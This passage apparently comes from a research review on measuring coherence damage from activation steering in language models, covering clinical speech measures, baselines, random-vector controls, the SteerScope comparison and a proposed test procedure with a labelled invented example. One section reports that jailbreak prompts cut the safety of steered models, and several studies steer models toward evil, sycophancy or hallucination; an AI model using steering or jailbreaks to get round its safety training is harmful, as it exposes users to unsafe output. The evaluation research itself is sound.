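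The classifier's baselines are also a problem, because for six of the 11 models it rated the unsteered Cinderella story as most likely scrambled. Four of the six were recent Qwen models, which should be able to tell a fairy tale coherently. The repetition penalty of 1.25 may have caused this, and a similar penalty may have caused the misspelt names in the *Typhoon* study.

### Why the studies disagree

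Roll and colleagues (2026) conclude that damaged models don't break down as people do, while Wang and colleagues conclude that models can simulate aphasia. Most of this disagreement comes from how the teams chose the damage. Roll's team damaged every part in turn and reported the overall pattern. The other two teams selected damage that they expected or found to resemble aphasia. Selecting damage this way can show that a damaged model can produce aphasia-like text, but not that it typically does.

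Roll's team looked for the best matches in their own data. Only one match, between anomic aphasia and damage to the "key" matrices of attention, remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The two profiles had a cosine similarity of 0.81, but the profile of healthy speakers had a similarity of 0.70 with the same damage, so we can learn little about aphasia from the match.

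The studies also conflict over whether damage to particular components can produce a particular type of aphasia. Wang's team report that it can, at least in OLMoE, where damage aimed at Wernicke's aphasia lowered the quotient faster. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, the heads for the two types overlapped heavily, and the type disappeared on new prompts. I find the second result more convincing because experts checked the labels and the researchers tested prompts they hadn't used in the search. They also tried an older method that ranks weights much as Wang's team did, and it reached its target in only 2 of 42 settings, though the models and details differed. Having the same experts label answers from Wang's damaged models would be a more direct test.

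### Derailment in schizophrenia

Aphasia mostly affects words and grammar, so research on schizophrenia may be more relevant to drift. Some people with schizophrenia slip from one idea to an unrelated one, which clinicians call *derailment*, or give answers that miss the question, which they call *tangentiality*. Brita Elvevåg and colleagues measured tangentiality in patients' interviews by comparing each answer with the interviewer's question, according to *The contribution of prosody to machine classification of schizophrenia*. A steered model's answer can be compared with its prompt in much the same way.

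Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, compared consecutive phrases instead. They interviewed 34 young people at high risk of psychosis for about an hour each, and five developed psychosis within two and a half years. A program used three features of the interviews: the lowest similarity between any two consecutive phrases, the length of the longest phrase, and how often the person used words such as "which". The program classified all 34 correctly, while the best prediction from clinical ratings was 79% accurate.

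The perfect accuracy is less meaningful than it appears. Predicting that none of the 34 participants would develop psychosis would have been right for 29 of them, or 85%, which is better than the clinical ratings. With only five cases and many possible features, some combination of features could also separate the groups by chance.

The lowest similarity is still useful for steered text, because one abrupt jump hardly changes an average. It would detect the jumps in answer C, which mixes closet and kitchen tips, but probably not the small steps from closets to soup in answer D. The minimum also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because more pairs could have a low value, so comparisons need texts of equal length.

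Later work gives reason to doubt that similarity measures coherence. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026) compared 131 automatic measures with human coherence ratings of English, Chinese and Danish texts. Only six tracked the ratings in all three languages, and nearly all the correlations were weaker than 0.3. The six included average similarity between adjacent sentences but not similarity between adjacent words. In the paper's example, scrambling "A fox jumped over the tree" raises the similarity of its adjacent words from 0.160 to 0.194.

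Perplexity was also one of the six, and less predictable text was rated as less coherent. Steered text that loops would not fit this pattern, because it is incoherent but very predictable. People seldom loop in this way, so a measure that works on patients' speech may still fail on a model's text.

Connectives are also an unreliable sign of coherence. *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* quotes a patient whose speech is full of words such as "when", "then" and "therefore" but only partly makes sense. The patient talks about tension and joy, then says "Therefore, I already have conned you".

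### How well the symptoms fit steered text

Many of the battery's symptoms have a clear counterpart in steered text:

| Symptoms in the battery | Counterpart in steered text | What is damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Neologisms, jargon | Garbled words | Fluency |
| Missing function words, misused grammar | Broken sentences | Fluency |
| Perseveration, stock phrases | Loops | Often local, sometimes the whole text |
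| Abandoned sentences, false starts | Restarts | Local coherence |
| Off-topic | Drift | Global coherence |
| None | Contradictions, invented facts | Consistency or accuracy |

The match is best for collapse and worst for global failures. Most of the 19 symptoms concern words, grammar or hesitation, and only the off-topic one is about whether the text keeps to its subject. Answers C and D would both get that mark, as would a soup recipe that never mentioned the closet. The test would also greatly understate the impairment of the stroke patients studied by Hoffman and colleagues, who lost global but not local coherence.

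Short answers make this worse. The open prompts call for three to five sentences, and Roll's team stopped their damaged models after 80 tokens, so the text has little room to drift. The yes-or-no marks also don't record how severe a fault is, so one repeated phrase counts the same as a page of loops. The clinical scale that the symptoms come from has five levels, which might suit steered text better.

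A model can fail some items for reasons unrelated to damage. The intact Llama-2 chat models copied none of the five test phrases exactly, because they added remarks such as "Sure!". Conversely, a low rate of anomia doesn't show that a model's choice of words is intact, because a model can choose a wrong word without the signs of searching that people with aphasia often show.

A version of the test for steered text could keep the separate marks for loops, invented words and broken grammar, and add marks for contradictions, invented facts and text that sounds like a chatbot. It would also need longer answers. The copying task is worth keeping if the unsteered model can do it. If a model steered toward cooking adds onions when asked to copy "The sun rises in the East", it has clearly made a mistake, because the task is only to repeat the sentence.

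## Separating the damage from the intended effect

The simplest way to measure the damage from steering is to score the unsteered and steered answers to the same prompts and subtract:

damage = M(unsteered) − M(steered)

Here M is any measure on which higher is better, so a positive result means steering made the text worse. For a measure on which lower is better, such as the share of answers that loop, the order of subtraction is reversed.

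Subtracting the baseline removes the faults the model would have produced anyway, but it also counts some of the changes steering is meant to make as damage. To separate the two, researchers need to compare steering with prompting for the same concept, compare methods that achieve the same effect, and steer with random vectors.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose an unsteered model loops on 20 of 100 prompts that ask for long lists, and the steered model loops on 30. The damage is the difference, 10 percentage points. If only 10 of the prompts cause loops in both conditions, then 20 prompts started looping under steering and 10 stopped. When the model picks its tokens at random, some of these changes would happen even without steering, and running the unsteered model twice on the same prompts shows how many.

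The measured damage also depends on which unsteered text is used as the baseline. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Niklas Herbster and colleagues tried to restore compassion in a model whose system prompt told it to be dismissive. Mean coherence was 94 out of 100 with a compassionate system prompt, 88 with the dismissive one, and 87 with the dismissive one plus ordinary steering. Steering therefore lowered coherence by one point under the same prompt, which is the damage as defined above. The steered text also scored seven points below text from the compassionate prompt, a comparison that shows whether steering is a good substitute for a better prompt.

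Steering can also improve a model's scores on tests used to measure damage. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering with some methods slightly raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When they reversed the vectors, these gains disappeared or became losses, so the side effect depended on the vector's direction and not only on its size.

### Changes that steering should make

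Answer A gives closet advice with kitchen comparisons, which is what a model steered toward cooking should write. But an entity grid and a measure of similarity to the prompt would both count those comparisons as damage.

Prompting a model to express the same concept gives a rough estimate of how much of the change is unavoidable. Suppose an instruction to mention cooking lowers the relevance score by 0.1 points, and steering that produces as many mentions of cooking lowers it by 0.4. About 0.3 points of the loss then come from the steering method rather than the concept. The estimate is rough because prompting can also damage text, as it did when Vechtomova and colleagues asked for experimental prose and got broken sentences.

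Sometimes a coherence rubric counts the intended effect as damage. In *Steering at the Source*, the coherence score covers clarity, lack of confusion and the absence of hallucinations, but hallucination is also one of the six traits that the researchers steered toward. A model that invented facts as intended would therefore lose coherence by definition. Anyone who steers toward a trait should first check that the coherence rubric doesn't penalise it.

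### Comparing methods at equal effect

A method that barely changes the text will also do little damage, so comparing damage alone favours weak methods, such as prompting in the Auto Steer test by Sprejer and colleagues. The averages in that test also combine very different cases. Answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 out of 5 for professionalism, so a request to be professional could barely raise the score. Humour started at 1.0. Auto Steer typically raised emotional and creative behaviours like humour to between 4 and 5, but coherence for humour fell to 1.4 on the smaller model.

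One solution is to adjust the strength of each method until the methods match on one of the two scores, then compare them on the other. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, matched coherence at 80 out of 100. For each method, they searched for two strengths, one with coherence just above 80 and one just below, and interpolated between their trait scores. For example, if one strength gives a coherence of 84 and a trait score of 60, and a slightly larger one gives 76 and 70, the trait score at a coherence of 80 is 65. They repeated this at the coherence that prompting had reached, which was evidently above 80, since every method had a lower trait score there.

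The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). The last two methods learn to imitate how a prompt changes the model's activations, so they steer strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others.

| Method | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector | 74.8 | 34.8 |
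| Vector trained to make prompted answers likely | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| Imitation of a prompt, one layer | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| Imitation of a prompt, all layers | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | – | 71.6 |

A single coherence cut-off can decide which method wins. The difference-of-means vector beats the trained vector at a coherence of 80 but is far behind it at the higher level. The one-layer imitation has a higher trait score than prompting if its coherence is allowed to drop to 80, but a lower score otherwise. Xenos and colleagues found a related problem when they reported the largest effect among strengths that scored above 85 for fluency and for following the prompt. Raising that minimum reduced the results of some methods but left those of several weak methods unchanged, because their text already met the higher standard. Publishing the whole curve of effect against damage avoids this problem.

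*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* instead compared methods after matching how closely the steered activations pointed in the concept's direction. This is useful for studying the mechanism, but methods matched this way may still differ in how much of the concept appears in the text. In the *Typhoon* study, the activations became cleaner by a detector's measure while the text got worse.

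Settings also need a test on new prompts. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with difference-of-means vectors and chose the strength that changed behaviour most while keeping the loss on three multiple-choice tests within a limit. Raj then tested each setting, unchanged, on questions not used to choose it. Only 9 of 24 settings still had a clear effect and stayed within a limit of one percentage point, compared with 40 of 55 for a limit of three points. The effects on behaviour hardly changed, so most of the failures came from the limits on damage. Some failures at the one-point limit may be due to statistical uncertainty, because a setting passed only if a cautious estimate of its loss was within the limit.

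The limits also protected only what Raj measured. At the three-point limit, accuracy on school maths problems fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points, but the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Similarly, limiting the loss of fluency would not protect a text's plan.

### SteerScope

SteerScope, a test suite by Yang and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of effect and damage. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used 500 target concepts and ran most steering methods at 14 strengths. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Other tests covered knowledge, maths, bias and safety.

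The team combined side effects into one figure by dividing the loss on each of 11 measures by the length of its scale and averaging the results. No steering method had a larger effect than prompting without also having larger side effects. A-PSR, the all-layer method by Heyman and Vandeputte, came closest. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model, with average side effects of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.12.

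The result doesn't depend much on how the 11 measures are weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method had both a larger effect and smaller side effects than prompting. When they put nearly all the weight on a few measures, this held in 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

The composite reflects coherence only weakly, however, because only two of the 11 measures concern the quality of the answer's text. If steering reduced fluency and relevance from 2 to 0 in every answer and changed nothing else, every answer would be useless. The composite would still be only 2/11, or 0.18, which is not much more than A-PSR's 0.12.

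The separate scores are more informative. Yang and colleagues made the vectors from English text, then tested them on the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For each method, they used the strength with the best *AxBench*-style combined score. In the table, each cell gives the change for English, then the average change for the other four languages. Changes are relative to the unsteered model, and scores run from 0 to 2.

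| Model and method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| 2B, HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| 2B, difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| 9B, prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
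| 9B, fixed instruction | 1.45 / 1.46 | 0.51 / 0.70 | −0.03 / −0.12 |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| 9B, HyperSteer | 1.25 / 1.32 | 0.44 / 0.82 | 0.09 / 0.20 |
| 9B, difference of means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |

(HyperSteer uses a second network to write a steering vector from a description of the concept. The "fixed instruction" tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense, while ordinary prompting uses an instruction written for each concept.)

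On the smaller model, the difference-of-means vector brought out the concept as well in other languages as in English, but the loss of relevance and fluency more than doubled. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare on that model, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. A steering strength that is safe for English prompts may therefore be too high for prompts in other languages.

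The table also shows why methods should be compared at equal effect. On the larger model, A-PSR lost five times as much relevance as ordinary prompting, but it also expressed the concept more strongly. The fixed instruction, which had about the same effect as A-PSR, lost two and a half times as much relevance as ordinary prompting but no fluency. Much of A-PSR's loss may therefore come from forcing an unrelated concept into an answer.

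SteerScope still measures language quality with a single score from 0 to 2, given by one judge. As in *AxBench*, the rubric excludes coherence with the wider context, and the answers were limited to 128 tokens. The relevance score covers only whether the text relates to the instruction's topic. The human check on these scores was also small, with five people each rating 30 steered answers in the original *AxBench* study. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with theirs, about the same as the 0.57 between the raters.

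### Random directions

If a steering vector for cooking makes a model ramble, the cause could be the vector's direction or just its length. Adding random vectors of the same length helps to distinguish these. If they cause as much rambling, length is enough to explain it. If the text stays coherent, the damage depends on the direction.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) requires random vectors as controls for any claim that a direction represents a concept. It also sets steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length, so random and concept vectors with the same setting are equally long. One random vector may be unusual, so researchers should use several. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, and its main estimate of a steering effect varied only from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on which one served as the control.

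Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, since later layers may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Raj therefore used three kinds of control, with 20 vectors of each of the first two kinds per setting:

- random vectors as long as the real one
- vectors made from the same examples, but with the positive and negative labels swapped at random
- random vectors scaled until they changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did

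On average, the real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124, while all three controls had an effect close to zero. The effect on behaviour was therefore not just a result of disturbing the model. Raj used the controls to test the intended effect, but they could test damage in the same way.

Random vectors alone can still be too easy a comparison. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with vectors that stood for a task and compared them with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, the right vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the four others exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random vector and 0.61 to 0.67 for three meaningful vectors that did not stand for the task. Comparing it with the random vector alone would have suggested that the direction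 mattered. A study of a cooking vector should therefore also try a vector for something unrelated, such as gardening.

SteerScope includes a control with shuffled labels. On the smaller model in English, the control lowered relevance by 0.01 points and fluency by less than 0.01, while the real difference-of-means vector lowered them by 0.27 and 0.26. This suggests that the concept caused the damage, but the control may simply have been weaker, because Yang and colleagues ran it at its own best strength and did not match the size of the push.

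### Inducing and suppressing a trait

Adding a vector and subtracting it can do different amounts of damage. *Steering at the Source* tested both directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using vectors for six traits, such as evil, humour and helplessness. For all six traits in both models, coherence fell in both directions, but at lower strengths and more steeply when the steering induced a trait than when it suppressed one.

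The researchers think that inducing an extreme trait makes the model's text less like what it normally writes. That is plausible, but the judge may also rate a malicious or helpless answer as less clear than a neutral one of equal quality. Comparing steered answers with prompted answers that show the same amount of the trait would help separate these two explanations.

The standard tests largely failed to detect the difference. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. In Qwen, perplexity got worse by similar amounts in both directions. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, fell only after coherence had collapsed.

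To reduce the damage, the researchers steered the output of three attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They compared the options by averaging the best trait score available at each coherence level, from 80 up to the highest level that all the options could reach. For humour in Qwen, this average was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the usual place in the residual stream. Steering the three heads scored highest in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. This average depends less on any single cut-off, but it still relies on coherence scores from one judge.

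### Steering fewer tokens

Herbster and colleagues tried to reduce damage by leaving some tokens alone. They trained a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers, or from compassionate and dismissive ones. For each token, they measured how far its activation h lay along the steering direction, written as ρ, and steered only if ρ was below the classifier's boundary m. In the version that best preserved the model's other abilities, the change was

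h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

where v has length 1. With α = 1, this reflects the activation across the boundary. If m = 0, a token at −3 moves to 3, a token at −0.1 moves to 0.1, and a token at 2 stays where it is. A second version moves every token below the boundary to the same target value.

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token steered | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
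| Moved to a target value | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Reflected across the boundary | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

In steering toward compassion, reflection gave the most coherent answers but also the least compassionate ones, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. For honesty, its answers were as coherent as those from steering every token, but the effect was much smaller. The benefits were clearer in ten-turn conversations, where the selective versions avoided the loss of coherence caused by steering every token toward compassion, and reflection caused the least repetition.

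Herbster and colleagues checked the judge's scores with measures that don't use a judge. They calculated how improbable the steered text was under the unsteered model with a good system prompt, and how similar the text's embedding was to the embeddings of that model's answers. Both measures mostly favoured the same settings as the judge. They also found that steering every token too strongly toward compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

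These checks worked partly because the goal was to restore something the model could already write, so a successful answer should resemble the good baseline. An answer about closets that has been steered toward weddings should differ from an ordinary one, so a better reference would be the answers of a model prompted to mention weddings. The surprise measure covered only the first 50 tokens, so it would miss a loop that started later.

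### Damage to related abilities

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide side effects by how close they are to the target. They call a method specific if it changes only what it should, and distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- *General specificity* means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
- *Control specificity* means that closely related behaviour stays the same.
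- *Robust specificity* means that the related behaviour also stays the same under unusual or hostile prompts.

Their example is steering a model to stop refusing harmless requests, such as asking how to make a prop knife for a play, while still refusing harmful ones. They measured each kind of specificity as the steered score minus the unsteered score, so a negative number means damage.

Tests on plain harmful requests missed most of the damage that five steering methods did to the safety of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Safety on those requests changed by between −0.10 and +0.01, from a baseline of 0.97. When the same requests came with a *jailbreak*, a text designed to get around a model's safety training, safety fell by 0.19 to 0.30, from a baseline of 0.55.

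The same division could help in studies of coherence. For a vector that makes stories stranger, closely related behaviour might include keeping the same narrator throughout. A harder test would check whether the narrator stays the same in long stories or after many turns of conversation. General specificity needs to be measured with care, because Goyal and Daumé measured fluency by perplexity, which can improve when a model repeats itself.

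### A test procedure

The following proposed procedure combines the methods and results above. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Fix the conditions.** Use the same prompts, length limit, repetition penalty and method of picking tokens throughout. Include some prompts that need long answers, since a short answer has little room to drift. Run the unsteered model twice to see how much scores vary by chance.
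2. **Sweep the strength.** Try at least six strengths, expressed as a fraction of the activation's length, and treat adding and subtracting the vector as separate experiments. Choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.
3. **Add controls.** Prompt the model for the same concept. At every strength, also try at least five random vectors of the same length and one vector for an unrelated concept.
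4. **Score the target effect separately.** Compare methods at strengths that produce the same amount of the concept.
5. **Report each kind of damage separately.** Count sentences that don't follow from the one before, answers that leave the request for good, and answers that loop or collapse. Add contradictions and invented facts if the task makes them likely.
6. **Keep every answer in the total.** Raj removed 12 of 288 sets of answers before judging because at least one answer in each had not ended after 4,096 tokens. An answer that never ends is itself a possible sign of damage.
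7. **Check a random sample by hand.** Have several people rate answers from all conditions sentence by sentence, without knowing which condition produced them. Maimon and Tsarfaty's raters agreed better with this method than with a single overall rating.

For one vector and 100 prompts, this requires 200 unsteered answers, 100 prompted ones and 4,200 from the steered model (seven vectors at six strengths). A model judge can rate that many, but people could rate only perhaps 40 answers per condition.

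### Two methods with the same score

In this invented example, researchers use the procedure to compare two methods of steering a model toward cooking. Method X has a concept score of 1.2 out of 2 at one strength and 1.6 at the next. Method Y has a score of 1.4 at one of its strengths. The researchers run X again halfway between its two strengths, and it also scores 1.4. They then compare 100 answers per condition:

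| | Unsteered | Prompted | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score (0–2) | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Holistic coherence score (0–100) | 92 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Sentences that don't follow from the last | 2% | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| Answers that leave the question for good | 1% | 3% | 4% | 32% |
| Answers that loop | 1% | 1% | 18% | 2% |

Both methods have the same effect and the same holistic score, so they would look equally good in a study that reported only those two measures. But most of X's damage is loops and broken links, while Y's is drift. X's 18 looping answers might average 5 points and the rest 84, while Y's 32 drifting answers might average 28 and the rest 90, which gives both methods an overall average of about 70.

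Compared with the prompted model, X increases looping by 17 percentage points and drift by only 1, while Y increases looping by 1 point and drift by 29. The prompted answers contain just as much about cooking, so cooking content alone doesn't explain either problem.

Suppose random vectors as long as X's make 15% of answers loop, while those as long as Y's make only 2% drift. X's loops would then come mostly from the size of the push, so steering fewer tokens or an earlier layer might help. Y's drift would depend on the direction of its vector. If the gardening vector doesn't cause drift either, the researchers could look for a fault in the cooking vector, such as having been trained only on recipes.

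Raters then check 40 answers from each condition. This gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for Y's drift rate of 32%, which is enough to confirm that Y drifts more than X. The sample is too small to distinguish a rate of 4% from one of 8%, a difference of only one or two answers. The sentence-by-sentence ratings also show where the drift starts. If it usually starts around the tenth sentence, Y may be fine for short answers.

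Which method is better depends on how the text will be used. A program can easily detect X's loops and regenerate those answers, which would leave text with an average score of about 84. Y's drift is much harder to detect automatically, but it would hardly matter to someone who needed only one-line captions.
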